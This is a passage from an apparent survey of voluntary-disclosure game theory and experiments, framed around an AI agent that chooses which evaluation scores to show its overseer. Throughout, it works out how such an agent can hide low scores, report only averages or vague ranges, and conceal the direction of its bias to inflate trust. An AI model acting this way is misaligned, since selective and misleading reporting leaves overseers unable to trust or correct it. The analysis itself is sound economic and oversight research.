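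Receivers had more trouble when more types wanted to masquerade as other types, even without cycles. The table covers the games in which full disclosure was an equilibrium.

| Game | Correct guesses | Correct guesses after silence | Receivers who treated silence as coming from a worst-case type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle, one type wants to masquerade | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| No cycle, two types want to masquerade | 73% | 50% | 68% |
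| Cycle, but full disclosure is an equilibrium | 72% | 51% | 8% |

In the game with a cycle, senders with two yellow cards wanted to pass for senders with two blue cards, and vice versa. Senders with one of each wanted the receiver to identify them. In theory, the receiver could deter silence by guessing a mixed pair, since senders with matching cards earned no points from that guess. But a sender with a mixed pair could secure 3 points by showing both cards and had no reason to stay silent. Receivers almost never guessed a mixed pair after silence, so senders with matching cards did not face the deterrent that full disclosure required.

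Hagenbach and Perez-Richet explain the results with a simpler kind of reasoning. Players reject an option if its best possible result is no better than the worst possible result of another option. They then repeat the comparison, leaving out whatever the other player would reject. About 97% of receivers' choices and 86% of senders' choices passed this test, partly because many choices could not fail it. At the hardest step, senders who could make a mistake did so a third of the time. In the game with a cycle in the table, this reasoning rules out full disclosure, even though full disclosure is an equilibrium.

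## When the facts have several dimensions

Most reports cover more than one attribute, so a sender can show its strengths and leave out its weaknesses. This alone does not prevent unraveling. If the receiver knows that the sender could show everything, it counts each omission against the sender separately.

Suppose the agent in the running example has two independent scores, one for accuracy and one for speed, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The overseer's trust is now the expected sum of the two, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The overseer knows that the agent has both scores, and the agent can show either, both or neither without penalty. Each score then unravels separately, just as a single score does. An agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a trust of 0.9 if it shows only the 0.9, and 1.0 if it shows both.

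*Equilibrium Voluntary Disclosures when Firms Possess Random Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Dye and Finn, 2007) confirms this for a seller with a random number of pieces of evidence. Buyers know that the seller always has at least one piece, yet in equilibrium the seller sometimes discloses nothing. If buyers knew how many pieces the seller had, the seller would disclose everything.

Other explanations based on the number of attributes often rely on a second friction. *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* argues that sellers can steer buyers of complex products into bad choices, but cannot do this to rational buyers of a product with one easily disclosed quality, such as a battery's lifespan. Its definition of complexity includes the cost of informing people about every relevant dimension, and such a cost stops unraveling even when there is only one attribute.

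The argument works only if trust rises with each score and the agent wants as much trust as possible. Otherwise, the attributes can produce the cycles among types described in the previous section.

### Scores that arrive separately or together

Doubt about whether the agent has evidence still prevents full disclosure, but what the agent hides now depends on how the two scores arrive. Suppose first that each score is missing with probability 0.25, independently of the other. Seeing one score then tells the overseer nothing about whether the other exists. The threshold of one third derived earlier applies to each score, and is also the value the overseer assigns to any score it doesn't see. An agent with 0.9 and 0.1 shows the 0.9, hides the 0.1 and gets a trust of 1.23, compared with 1.0 if it showed both.

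Now suppose that the scores arrive together or not at all, perhaps because one test run produces both, and that both are missing with probability 0.25. Showing either score proves that the agent has the other. The overseer therefore treats a single hidden score as zero, and the agent does best to show both or neither. Its decision depends only on the sum, which has a mean of 1. For any t up to 1, the probability that the sum is below t is t²/2, so Jung and Kwon's condition becomes

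0.25 × (1 − t) = 0.75 × t³/6,

which gives a threshold of about 0.77.

| Agent's scores | Separate arrival: shows | Trust | Joint arrival: shows | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 only | 1.23 | Both | 1.00 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.6 only | 0.93 | Neither | 0.77 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | Neither | 0.67 | Neither | 0.77 |
| None | Neither | 0.67 | Neither | 0.77 |

Having the scores arrive together rules out partial reports but makes complete silence more common. The overseer sees neither score 47% of the time, compared with 25% when the scores arrive separately. Some agents hide an above-average score, such as the 0.6 in the table, because showing it would also reveal the 0.1.

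In an intermediate case, suppose an agent that has one score also has the other 95% of the time. After an agent shows a 0.9, the overseer sees only a 5% chance that the second score is missing, and the threshold for showing that score falls to 0.18. The agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 still hides the 0.1, but the overseer's trust in it is only 1.08.

*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) applies the same reasoning to a manager who may learn two signals of a firm's value. It extends a one-period model from *Selective disclosures in the presence of uncertainty about information endowment* (Pae, 2005). A manager who has disclosed one signal discloses the other only if it exceeds the market's estimate of it. If the market became certain that the manager had a second signal, unraveling would force the manager to disclose it.

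### Disclosing only the average

An overseer that cares only about the sum of two scores loses nothing if the agent reports only their average. Unraveling forces the agent to reveal the sum, but not necessarily the individual scores. The individual scores matter when receivers differ in how they value them, and a seller can then profit by reporting only the average.

Celik and Drugov (2022), in *Score Disclosure*, study a monopolist whose product has two qualities, q₁ and q₂. A buyer with tastes θ₁ and θ₂ values the product at θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂. The seller knows the qualities but not the tastes. In the examples here, tastes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and production is free.

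When buyers know that a product has qualities (1, 0), their values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best price is 0.5, which half of buyers pay, so the average profit per potential buyer is 0.25. When buyers know that the qualities are (½, ½), their values cluster around 0.5, because few buyers have extreme tastes for both qualities. The seller can then charge 0.41 and sell to two thirds of buyers, for a profit of 0.27. Balanced products are more profitable because their best price is below the average value, where clustering increases demand.

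A seller with the (1, 0) product can get the same benefit by disclosing only that its two qualities average 0.5. Buyers then expect each quality to be 0.5 and behave as if the product were balanced.

This is an equilibrium. Buyers interpret vague claims skeptically, so a seller can't use one to overstate the average. A seller who revealed the separate qualities would earn the same if the product were perfectly balanced, and less otherwise.

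Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if buyers who see only the average assume the most unbalanced product consistent with it. A seller with qualities (0.6, 0.2) earns 0.204 by disclosing both. If buyers took a report of "average 0.4" to mean (0.8, 0), the seller would earn 0.200 by sending it. In the equilibrium where sellers disclose averages, the seller earns 0.218 from the same report.

Sellers who know their product therefore do at least as well by disclosing only its average quality as by disclosing everything, and strictly better unless the product is perfectly balanced. Their expected profit before they know the product is also higher. If both qualities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it is about 0.272 with averages and 0.2625 with full disclosure. Expected profit would also be 0.272 if no seller disclosed anything, because profit from a product that buyers expect to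 be balanced is proportional to its expected quality. But sellers with a high average would reveal it, so silence by everyone is not an equilibrium.

Celik and Drugov also apply a test for choosing between equilibria, developed by Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite in 1993. If a message is unexpected in one equilibrium but used in another, and the senders who use it are better off in that other equilibrium, the receiver should attribute the message to those senders. Buyers who hear "average 0.4" should then expect the usual mix of products with that average, so a seller with (0.8, 0) would abandon full disclosure, which therefore fails the test. Disclosing only the average passes.

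Buyers can gain or lose when the seller hides a product's separate qualities. For the (1, 0) product, hiding them lowers the price from 0.5 to 0.41, and buyers' average gain rises from 0.125 to 0.137 even though they choose less well. For a product with qualities (0.6, 0.4), the price rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41, and buyers' average gain falls from 0.144 to 0.137.

The result depends on low production costs. If the product costs at least its average quality to make, the seller must charge a price that only buyers with unusually high values will pay. Unbalanced products have more such buyers, so the seller prefers to reveal both qualities. At intermediate costs, the seller fully discloses very unbalanced products and reveals only the average quality of the rest.

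In *Disclosing Multiple Product Attributes*, Sun considers a product with two attributes, quality, which all buyers rank the same way, and a second attribute that is a matter of taste. When buyers already know the quality, a seller with a better product is less likely to disclose the second attribute, and even the seller of the best product may not disclose it. A plausible reason is that a very good product appeals to most buyers until some learn that it doesn't suit their taste.

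### Choosing the attribute each receiver will like

A sender who knows the receiver's tastes can choose the attribute that will impress that receiver most. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) gives the example of ski resorts that advertise family activities to parents and parties to younger users. In the paper's model, a product has two attributes whose values to the receiver are independent, and the sender can show only one. The sender shows the attribute the receiver will value more if it knows the receiver's tastes, and otherwise in effect picks one at random.

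Suppose both values are uniform between 0 and 1. If the sender chooses which attribute to reveal at random, a receiver who sees a value of 0.8 adds 0.5 for the hidden attribute and estimates 1.3. If the receiver knows that the sender picked the better attribute, the hidden value must be below 0.8 and averages 0.4, so the estimate is 1.2. Hoffmann and colleagues call this receiver wary. An unwary receiver assumes the choice was random and still estimates 1.3.

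The receiver accepts the product if the estimate is at least the value of an alternative. The table shows how often this happens.

| Value of the alternative | Random attribute | Better attribute, wary receiver | Better attribute, unwary receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 84% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 36% | 51% |

A wary receiver benefits when the sender chooses which attribute to show, because the hidden attribute can be no better than the one shown. When the alternative is worth 0.6, the receiver's average payoff is 1.032 if the sender shows the better attribute and 1.005 if it picks at random. An unwary receiver gets 1.005 in both cases because, with uniform values, the losses from the extra bad products it accepts exactly offset the gains from the extra good ones.

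The sender, however, may be better off if it cannot learn the receiver's tastes. When the alternative is worth 0.6, the receiver accepts 90% of the time if the sender is known to pick an attribute at random, but a wary receiver accepts only 84% of the time. If the receiver expected a random choice, the sender could raise acceptance to 99% by secretly learning the receiver's tastes and showing the better attribute. The receiver is wary because they expect the sender to do this.

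Privacy rules can solve this problem for the sender but leave the receiver worse off. If a firm must ask for consent before collecting personal data, it can commit to choosing at random which attribute to show by not asking. Consumers then lose the benefit of the more informative choice. Hoffmann and colleagues show that this concern fades with enough competition, because firms want to show each consumer the better attribute when consumers have better alternatives.

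These results assume fixed prices. A monopolist that also uses personal data to set individual prices can leave even wary consumers worse off. The benefit to wary receivers depends on how values are distributed, but it holds for many common distributions, including the normal.

### One number or two in the laboratory

Receivers might be more suspicious when a sender discloses one attribute and withholds another than when the sender discloses nothing. Farina and Leccese (2025) tested this in *Hiding a Flaw?* with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a game with one secret number, and half played a game with two. Each number was drawn independently from the whole numbers 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender could show or hide each number, and the receiver then guessed its value. Senders earned more when guesses were higher, and receivers earned more when guesses were more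 accurate. In the two-number game, pay depended on one of the numbers, chosen at random.

Participants kept the same role for 50 rounds, with a new random partner each round and no feedback on results. In the last 20 rounds, senders also predicted how receivers would guess, and receivers estimated the hidden numbers. More accurate predictions and estimates gave them a better chance of a prize.

Senders disclosed more when they had a second number, although in theory it should have left disclosure unchanged or reduced it. Full disclosure is an equilibrium in both games, but there are other equilibria because guesses had to be whole numbers. In one equilibrium of the two-number game, senders with low pairs such as 1 and 3 show nothing.

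| Secret number | Shown in the one-number game | Shown in the two-number game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 92% | 91% |
| 5 | 95% | 93% |
| All | 57% | 65% |

The increase was clearest for the number 2. It was significant only at the 10% level for the number 1, and there was no significant change for higher numbers.

Senders with two numbers showed both 47% of the time, just one 37% of the time, and neither 17% of the time. When they showed just one, it was almost always the higher number or one of two equal numbers. Whether they showed a number also depended on the other one. They showed a 2 about 36% of the time when the other number was a 1, but about 56% of the time when it was a 3, 4 or 5.

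The beliefs help explain why disclosure increased.

| Average for a hidden number | One-number game | Two-number game, both hidden | Two-number game, one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that senders expected | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Receivers' actual guess | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Receivers' stated estimate | 1.99 | 2.36 | 2.44 |
| True value | 1.79 | 1.91 | 1.83 |

Senders expected receivers to be most skeptical after seeing one number and not the other. But receivers guessed higher in the two-number game than in the one-number game, and their estimates of a hidden number did not differ significantly whether or not they saw the other number. They often thought the hidden number might be higher than the one shown. Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treated the two disclosure decisions as unrelated, although the same sender had made both. Because senders expected more skepticism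 than they met, they showed more low numbers than was profitable.

The difference in expected guesses is small, but it matters most to a sender with a 2, who has little reason to prefer either option if the expected guess after hiding it is 1.98 and a clearer reason to show it if the expected guess is 1.75. This fits the large increase in disclosure of 2s but doesn't explain why senders showed more 1s, since even a guess of 1.75 is better for the sender than revealing a 1. The evidence on beliefs after partial disclosure is also fairly limited, with only 200 observations.

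## When the direction of the sender's bias is unknown

Skeptical inference works only if the receiver knows which facts the sender would hide. If an agent might want low trust instead of high trust, an agent that stays silent could be hiding either a high score or a low one. The problem remains even if everyone knows that the agent has a score and can freely show it.

Uncertainty about the direction of the sender's bias creates a cycle in the masquerade relation. An agent with a score of 0.2 that wants high trust would like to pass for an agent with a score of 0.8 that wants low trust, and vice versa, so silence has no worst-case type.

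### A small share of opposite bias

Suppose a share p of agents want trust to be as high as possible ("upward" agents) and the rest want it to be as low as possible ("downward" agents). The overseer knows p but not which kind of agent it faces. If the silence value is s, upward agents hide scores below s and downward agents hide scores above it. For the overseer's estimate to be right on average, the extra trust that upward agents gain must equal the trust that downward agents shed:

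p × s²/2 = (1 − p) × (1 − s)²/2.

On the left, an upward agent hides its score with probability s and gains s/2 on average when it does. The right side applies the same reasoning to downward agents. Rearranging and taking square roots gives

s/(1 − s) = √((1 − p)/p).

When 90% of agents are upward agents (p = 0.9), the silence value is 0.25. Upward agents withhold the lowest quarter of their scores and downward agents withhold the highest three quarters of theirs, so agents withhold 30% of all scores. In general, the share they withhold is √(p(1 − p)).

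| Share of downward agents | Silence value | Share of all scores hidden | Silence value if the same share had no score instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 43% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.41 |

A small chance that the agent is biased downward protects upward-biased agents about as well as an equal chance that it has no evidence. A downward-biased agent loses (1 − s)²/2 in trust on average, while an agent without a score loses 0.5 − s. The difference is s²/2, which is tiny when s is small.

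The main difference is that only the overseer is worse off here than under full disclosure. With p = 0.9, upward agents average 0.03 more trust, and downward agents average 0.28 less, which is what they want. Agents without a score lose trust because they cannot prove they have none, but here every silent agent could show its score and prefers not to. If the overseer learned the agent's direction, it could treat an upward agent's silence as a score of 0 and a downward agent's silence as a score of 1, and full disclosure would return.

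### Senders who can understate but not exaggerate

*Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain* (Wolinsky, 2003) presents an early model of this problem. According to *Consulting an Expert with Potentially Conflicting Preferences* (Lanzi and Mathis, 2007), the sender in that model wants either to maximise or to minimise the receiver's action, and can understate favourable evidence but not exaggerate it. In the running example, an agent with a score of 0.6 could prove that it scored at least 0.6, but not that it scored no higher.

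Downward agents then understate every score. The overseer learns nothing about their scores, so these agents have the same effect as agents without a score. The threshold is the one from Jung and Kwon's condition, with 1 − p in place of the chance of ignorance. With p = 0.9, upward agents with scores above 0.24 prove them in full, and everyone else gets a trust of 0.24. Downward agents with scores below 0.24 are now worse off under this arrangement, because they cannot prove how low their scores are.

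Lanzi and Mathis show that one-sided proof matters even if the receiver knows what the sender wants. Suppose an overseer wants to approve projects that score at least 0.5. If the agent is more eager and would approve anything above 0.3, the overseer can demand proof that a project scores at least 0.5 and make the right decision every time. If the agent is more reluctant and wants approval only above 0.7, it can withhold proof for every project below 0.7. Those projects average 0.35, so the overseer rejects them all, including the ones between 0.5 and 0.7 that it would want to approve. Demanding more proof doesn't help, because the agent wants those projects rejected.

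Accounting researchers cite Einhorn's *Voluntary disclosure under uncertainty about the reporting objective* (2007) for the idea that firms can withhold information because investors are unsure what managers want. For example, a manager about to sell shares wants a high price, while one about to receive stock options may want a low one.

### Which facts go missing

Gao (2024) finds in *Essays on Communication and Signaling* that when biases are moderate, disclosure follows one of two opposite patterns, depending on how strongly the sender and the receiver respond to the facts.

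In Gao's example, a voter follows a journalist who has evidence about how much the government should spend. The evidence points to a value θ, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The journalist's ideal level of spending is θ + x, where x is a private bias spread evenly over the same range. The voter's ideal is cθ, so a voter with a larger c reacts more strongly to the evidence. Biases in the two directions balance, so the voter supports a level of 0 if the journalist stays silent. The journalist stays silent if 0 is closer to θ + x than cθ is.

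Suppose first that c = 1. A journalist with a bias of 0.2 hides θ when it is between −0.4 and 0. Like the earlier agent that wanted trust slightly above its score, the journalist omits slightly unfavourable facts but reports very unfavourable ones, because hiding those would move the voter too far.

When c = 3, the same journalist hides all negative values and all values above 0.4. If θ is 0.8, the journalist's ideal is 1, but the voter would support 2.4 after seeing the evidence, so the journalist would rather the voter stayed at 0. The journalist now reports only small favourable facts and withholds big news even when it favours the journalist's side.

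| Size of the fact (θ, ignoring its sign) | Chance of disclosure, c = 1 | Chance of disclosure, c = 2 | Chance of disclosure, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

More diverse biases reduce communication when c = 1 but increase it when c = 3. When c = 1, an unbiased journalist reports everything, while one with a bias of 0.5 or more in either direction hides half of all facts. When c = 3, an unbiased journalist reports nothing, because the voter would overreact to any fact, while a strongly biased one reports half.

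Gao applies this to the media. Outlets whose preferences change with the facts would all carry the most important headlines and differ in the details they skip. Outlets that want their audience to hold a particular belief regardless of the facts would avoid big news and compete over minor stories.

Gao also proves, more generally, that senders withhold some high signals and some low ones in every equilibrium if the most extreme actions they might want lie beyond the receiver's own extremes in both directions. In the example, knowing the direction of the journalist's bias restores full disclosure if c is below 2, but not necessarily if c is higher.

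### Hiding behind a vague report

Senders can do even better if they may report a range instead of an exact fact. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) allows the sender to report any range that includes the truth. Suppose one agent has a score of 0.4 and wants trust to be 0.1 above its score, and another has a score of 0.6 and wants trust to be 0.1 below. Both can truthfully report "between 0.4 and 0.6". If the two are equally common, the overseer's trust is 0.5, which is what each agent wants.

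If biases are spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15, every agent whose score is far enough from the ends of the scale can get its ideal trust this way. The overseer's trust is then off by 0.075 on average. If biases are instead spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.2, downward agents still get their ideal trust, but upward agents can raise trust by at most 0.027 because there are too few downward agents to be mistaken for. The overseer's average error falls to 0.033, even though some agents are more biased than before.

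Mezzetti's published version (2025) extends the result to less regular cases by comparing the weighted numbers of senders on each side who want the same action. All senders on the side with less weight, and some on the other side, get their ideal action. The 2020 paper concludes that receivers should worry more about not knowing the direction of an expert's bias than about its size, and that experts gain from being "poker faced".

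### When learning the direction hurts the receiver

In Mezzetti's model, the receiver always gains from learning the direction of the bias. Li and Liu's preliminary paper *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) finds that the receiver can fail to gain if the sender may also have no evidence.

Suppose a quarter of agents have no score. Half of all agents want the overseer's trust to be 0.1 above their score, and the other half want it to be 0.1 below. Each agent must show its exact score or stay silent. If the overseer doesn't know which direction an agent prefers, it gives silent agents a trust of 0.5. Upward agents then hide scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and downward agents hide scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Agents without a score also get 0.5, which is the right estimate for them.

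If the overseer learns that an agent is upward, the agent hides scores between 0.24 and 0.44, as in the earlier example with a known bias of 0.1. The hidden range has moved but is no narrower. The overseer now assigns 0.44 to an upward agent without a score and 0.56 to a downward one. Learning the direction therefore makes the overseer's estimates of these agents worse without getting it any more scores.

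Larger biases reverse this result. If agents want trust to be 0.25 away from their scores, upward agents hide everything below 0.5 when their direction is unknown, but only scores below 0.33 when it is known, because the end of the scale cuts the hidden range short. When a quarter of agents are ignorant and the overseer's loss is its average squared error, Li and Liu's formula gives a break-even bias of about 0.20, above which learning the direction helps the overseer. If only 1% of agents are ignorant, the break-even bias falls to about 0.09, so learning the direction helps in most cases. If agents always have scores, it helps at any size of bias. Senders prefer not to reveal their direction, so the receiver can't rely on them to disclose it.

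### Staying silent to look unbiased

Senders may care what their reports suggest about their motives. In *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach 2025), some senders share the receiver's aims and others are biased, but both kinds want to look unbiased. Orzach's main example is a social scientist with data on a politically sensitive question. In one survey Orzach cites, 91% of psychology professors said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor in their publications.

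Suppose an overseer must approve or reject a project that has a 40% chance of being good, and will reject it if there is no evidence. The agent is equally likely to be unbiased and want the right decision, or to be biased and always want approval. Biased agents have evidence 20% of the time and unbiased agents only 10%, perhaps because biased agents have more reason to look for it.

If every agent with evidence disclosed it, the overseer would put the chance that an agent is unbiased at 33% after disclosure and 53% after silence. An agent with proof that the project is good would therefore damage its reputation by showing it. If agents care enough about reputation, none of them shows the proof, and the overseer rejects a good project even though the overseer and both types of agent want good projects approved.

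Silence here comes from the link between having evidence and being biased, so it can occur without a conflict over the decision. That link can also help the receiver. If unbiased agents had evidence 20% of the time and biased agents 10%, the chance that an agent is unbiased would be 67% after disclosure and 47% after silence. Even biased agents would then have a reason to show evidence against the project.

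Orzach proves that the receiver can get all of the senders' evidence only if unbiased senders are more likely than biased ones to have evidence and senders care enough about reputation. If biased senders are more likely to have evidence, a strong concern for reputation can stop communication altogether, as in the example, but it does not always do so. When the facts vary continuously and biased senders always want a higher action, senders suppress facts that would raise the action above what the receiver would choose after silence. But there is an equilibrium in which unbiased senders still report facts that would lower the action below that level, because biased senders are less willing to report those facts.

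The result changes if the sender publicly commits to a disclosure rule before seeing any evidence, because the receiver can then judge the rule as well as the report. The receiver can treat any rule other than "disclose everything" as a sign of bias. Unbiased senders have no reason to choose another rule, and biased senders copy them if reputation matters enough. The receiver then sees all the evidence, whichever kind of sender is more likely to have it.

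If reputation matters little, commitment can hurt the receiver, because a biased sender will accept being recognised as biased and commit to the selective rule that serves it best, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does. Commitment also needs enforcement. Orzach compares commitment to pre-analysis plans, in which researchers state in advance which results they will report, but notes that someone with access to the data, such as a journal or sponsor, may have to enforce the plan.

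### Could the receiver learn the bias from past reports?

An overseer who deals with the same agent repeatedly might soon work out which way it is biased. In the example with p = 0.9, a single disclosure reveals the direction, because only upward agents disclose scores above 0.25 and only downward agents disclose scores below it. Silence only lowers the chance that the agent is upward from 90% to 75%. If the agent gets a new, independent score each time and ignores the future, the overseer will know its direction within three reports about 94% of the time. Once the overseer knows the direction, the agent has to disclose everything.

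An agent that looks ahead would be harder to interpret, because it would disclose less at the start to avoid revealing its direction. Suppose an upward agent with a score of 0.3 has one more report to make after this one. Disclosing the 0.3 gains it 0.05 in trust now but reveals its direction, so it can gain nothing by withholding next time. If it stays silent, the next silence value will be 0.37, and the chance to hide a low score then is worth about 0.07 on average, so the agent does better by staying silent now.

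Moderate biases also take longer to identify. In Gao's example with c = 1, a journalist who reports a fact of 0.8 might favour higher spending or have only a mild bias against it. The report raises the chance that the journalist favours higher spending from 50% to 71%. A report of 0.1 raises it to 95%, because nearly every journalist biased against higher spending would have left out such a small fact. The minor items in a sender's past reports can be better evidence of its bias than the major ones.

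The receiver can learn the bias more directly by checking what the sender withheld in the past. In the running example, a silent agent whose score turns out to have been 0.8 must have wanted low trust. But both methods work only if the bias stays the same from one report to the next. Gao points out that a receiver may know a sender well and still not know its preferences on a new issue.

When a receiver infers a sender's bias from past reports, senders also have a reason to influence what the receiver infers. In Orzach's model, this concern for reputation can lead even unbiased senders to suppress facts that the receiver would want to know, if biased senders are more likely to have evidence.

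## When several audiences hear the same report

Even if everyone knows what the sender wants, the report's readers may differ in what they want. A company's accounts reach investors, tax authorities, unions and competitors, and an AI agent's report may reach users, operators and developers. A fact that pleases one audience can displease another, so it may not be simply good or bad for the sender.

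Suppose the agent in the running example always has a score and sends one public report to two audiences. The first audience gives the agent a reward equal to its estimate of the score, and the second gives one minus its estimate. The agent's payoff is the sum of the square roots of the two rewards, so an increase in a small reward raises the payoff more than the same increase in a large one.

If every agent stays silent, both audiences estimate 0.5 and each agent's payoff is √0.5 + √0.5, or 1.41. An agent that discloses a score of 0.9 gets √0.9 + √0.1, or 1.26. The highest payoff from disclosing is also 1.41, for an agent with a score of 0.5. No agent gains by disclosing, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to stay silent.

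Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. Every agent wants the audiences' estimate to be close to 0.5, so the worst-case type is at one end of the scale. If both audiences treat silence as a score of 0, or both as a score of 1, a silent agent gets a payoff of 1, and no agent gets less than that by disclosing.

The average payoff is 1.33 under full disclosure. General silence raises it by 0.08, but the audiences learn nothing. Concealment can't raise the average when payoff equals trust, but it can here because the payoff is highest when the estimate is in the middle.

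### Why silence can be safer

The same arithmetic applies to a sender with a single audience whose tastes it doesn't know. If the audience is equally likely to reward high scores or low ones, and the sender's utility is the square root of its reward, its expected utility is half the sum above. Bond and Zeng (2022) study firms in this position in *Silence is safest*. In a summary of the same name on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they give the example of a politician deciding whether to release old tax returns. Some voters may want to see a high income, as a sign of success, while others may want a low one that excuses the low taxes the politician is known to have paid.

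Uncertainty about the audience doesn't by itself prevent unraveling. Suppose the audience rewards high scores with probability 0.55 and low scores otherwise, and the agent cares only about its expected reward. If the audience estimates the agent's score as x, the expected reward is 0.55x + 0.45(1 − x), which equals 0.45 + 0.1x. This rises with x, so the agents with the highest scores disclose first and the others follow, as before.

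The result changes if the agent is risk-averse, meaning that it dislikes variation in its reward. With square-root utility, there is an equilibrium in which only agents with scores between 0.47 and 0.72 disclose. Silent agents' scores average 0.47, so a silent agent gets a reward of either 0.47 or 0.53, depending on the audience. An agent with a score of 0.9 would get either 0.9 or 0.1 by disclosing. It stays silent because its expected utility is 0.70 from silence and 0.66 from disclosure. An agent with a score of 0.6 discloses because doing so gives it an expected utility of 0.71.

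Bond and Zeng find the same pattern in general, with senders staying silent when their information is extreme and disclosing it when it is intermediate. Silence is safe because senders at both extremes stay silent, so the audience forms a moderate estimate.

They also find that more risk-averse senders disclose less. If the audience rewards high scores with probability 0.6, full disclosure is the only equilibrium for a sender with square-root utility. But a more risk-averse sender, with logarithmic utility, also has an equilibrium in which it hides scores below 0.47 and above 0.72. When the audience is more risk-averse, senders disclose more, because silence leaves the audience exposed to risk.

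As evidence, Bond and Zeng cite a study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. They also cite one in which the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them. Both findings fit their model, but its explanation is doubtful for restaurants, since few diners would prefer a dirtier kitchen. Harbaugh and To's model, in which good senders rely on the receiver having a favourable hint about them from elsewhere, seems to fit restaurants better.

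### Competing for an investor's money

Suijs (2007), in *Voluntary disclosure of information when firms are uncertain of investor response*, studies a firm seeking capital from an investor who can also put money into a risk-free asset or another risky project. In the partial-disclosure equilibrium, the firm withholds both good and bad information and discloses only average information, to draw the investor's money away from the risk-free asset.

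An earlier model, in *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing* (Suijs, 2001), helps explain why a firm would hide good news. Two firms each earn a return slightly above or slightly below the typical level for their industry. The investor knows the typical level, but each firm knows only its own return. If the gap is one percentage point, a firm that earns 6% could be above the typical level in a 5% industry or below it in a 7% industry. Disclosing its return might therefore win the firm all of the investor's money or none.

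If industry returns are high, the investor will divide the money between two silent firms anyway, so disclosure only adds risk. If returns are low, the investor may choose an outside option when both firms stay silent, and a firm can do better by disclosing. In the partial-disclosure equilibrium of this model, firms therefore disclose low returns and withhold high ones.

Full disclosure is always an equilibrium of the 2001 model, but this equilibrium requires the investor to commit to assuming the worst about a silent firm. Suppose one firm discloses a return that the investor knows is the lower of the two possible returns. The silent firm's return must be at least as high, so without that commitment the investor would invest everything in the silent firm.

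### Rivals as readers

When a firm reports good news to investors, a competitor can also learn that the market is worth entering. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) is a standard source on this conflict. The cost of disclosure then depends on how the competitor responds, whereas in Jovanovic's model it is fixed in advance.

In Wagenhofer's *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (1990), an opponent who believes the firm's value is above some threshold takes an action that harms the firm. Suijs's *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (1999) sets out this model for a firm whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The firm's payoff is investors' estimate of its value, minus any cost from the opponent's action.

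Suppose the rival attacks if the estimate is at least 0.7, and an attack costs the firm 0.5. In one equilibrium, firms stay silent if their value is below 0.4 or between 0.7 and 0.9. Silent firms are worth 0.4 on average, so the rival does not attack them.

| Firm's value | Payoff if it discloses | Payoff if it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Silence |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Disclosure |
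| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Silence |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Disclosure |

Good firms can avoid attack by staying silent only because bad firms also stay silent. If only firms worth between 0.7 and 0.9 were silent, the rival would attack every silent firm.

Withholding raises firms' average payoff from 0.35 under full disclosure to 0.45, because the rival attacks 10% of firms instead of 30%. No firm does worse than under full disclosure, but the rival loses because it misses opportunities it would have taken. In another equilibrium, firms withhold less, hiding only values below 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8. If an attack cost less than 0.49, full disclosure would be the only equilibrium.

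Full disclosure is always an equilibrium of Wagenhofer's model, and silence by every firm never is. To support full disclosure, investors and the rival should assume that a silent firm has whichever value would leave it worst off after the rival responds, which is not always the lowest value. If the bar were 0.3 and an attack still cost 0.5, a firm worth 0.3 would be left with −0.2 after an attack, while a firm worth nothing would be left with 0 because the rival would ignore it. Investors and the rival should then assume that a silent firm is worth 0.3.

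Suijs adds a fixed cost of disclosure to the model. Full disclosure is then never an equilibrium, but an equilibrium in which every firm stays silent can exist. This happens, for example, when the disclosure cost is 0.1, the bar is 0.6 and the attack cost is at least 0.4. Without a rival, the same disclosure cost would keep only the worst 20% of firms silent.

Together, the two costs can also mean that only mediocre firms stay silent. Suppose disclosure costs 0.1, the bar is 0.3 and an attack costs 0.6. In one equilibrium, firms worth between 0.3 and 0.5 stay silent and the rival attacks them. Firms worth less than 0.3 pay to prove it, because the proof costs less than an attack. Firms worth more than 0.5 can't avoid the attack, but they pay to show investors that they are better than the silent firms.

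A rival's response to good news can hurt or help the firm that disclosed it, depending on how the two compete. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, news of high demand encourages the rival to produce more, which lowers the price. If they compete by setting prices, the same news encourages the rival to charge more, which helps the disclosing firm. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, finds that firms would commit in advance to share information about costs when they compete on quantity, and about demand when they compete on price. Once they know the facts, however, they may prefer a different policy.

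### When disclosure makes products easier to compare

Information given to customers can also change a rival's prices. Suppose a seller competes with a rival whose product is known to have quality 1. Both products cost nothing to make. Each customer values a product at its expected quality times a personal taste, and tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Customers can also buy nothing.

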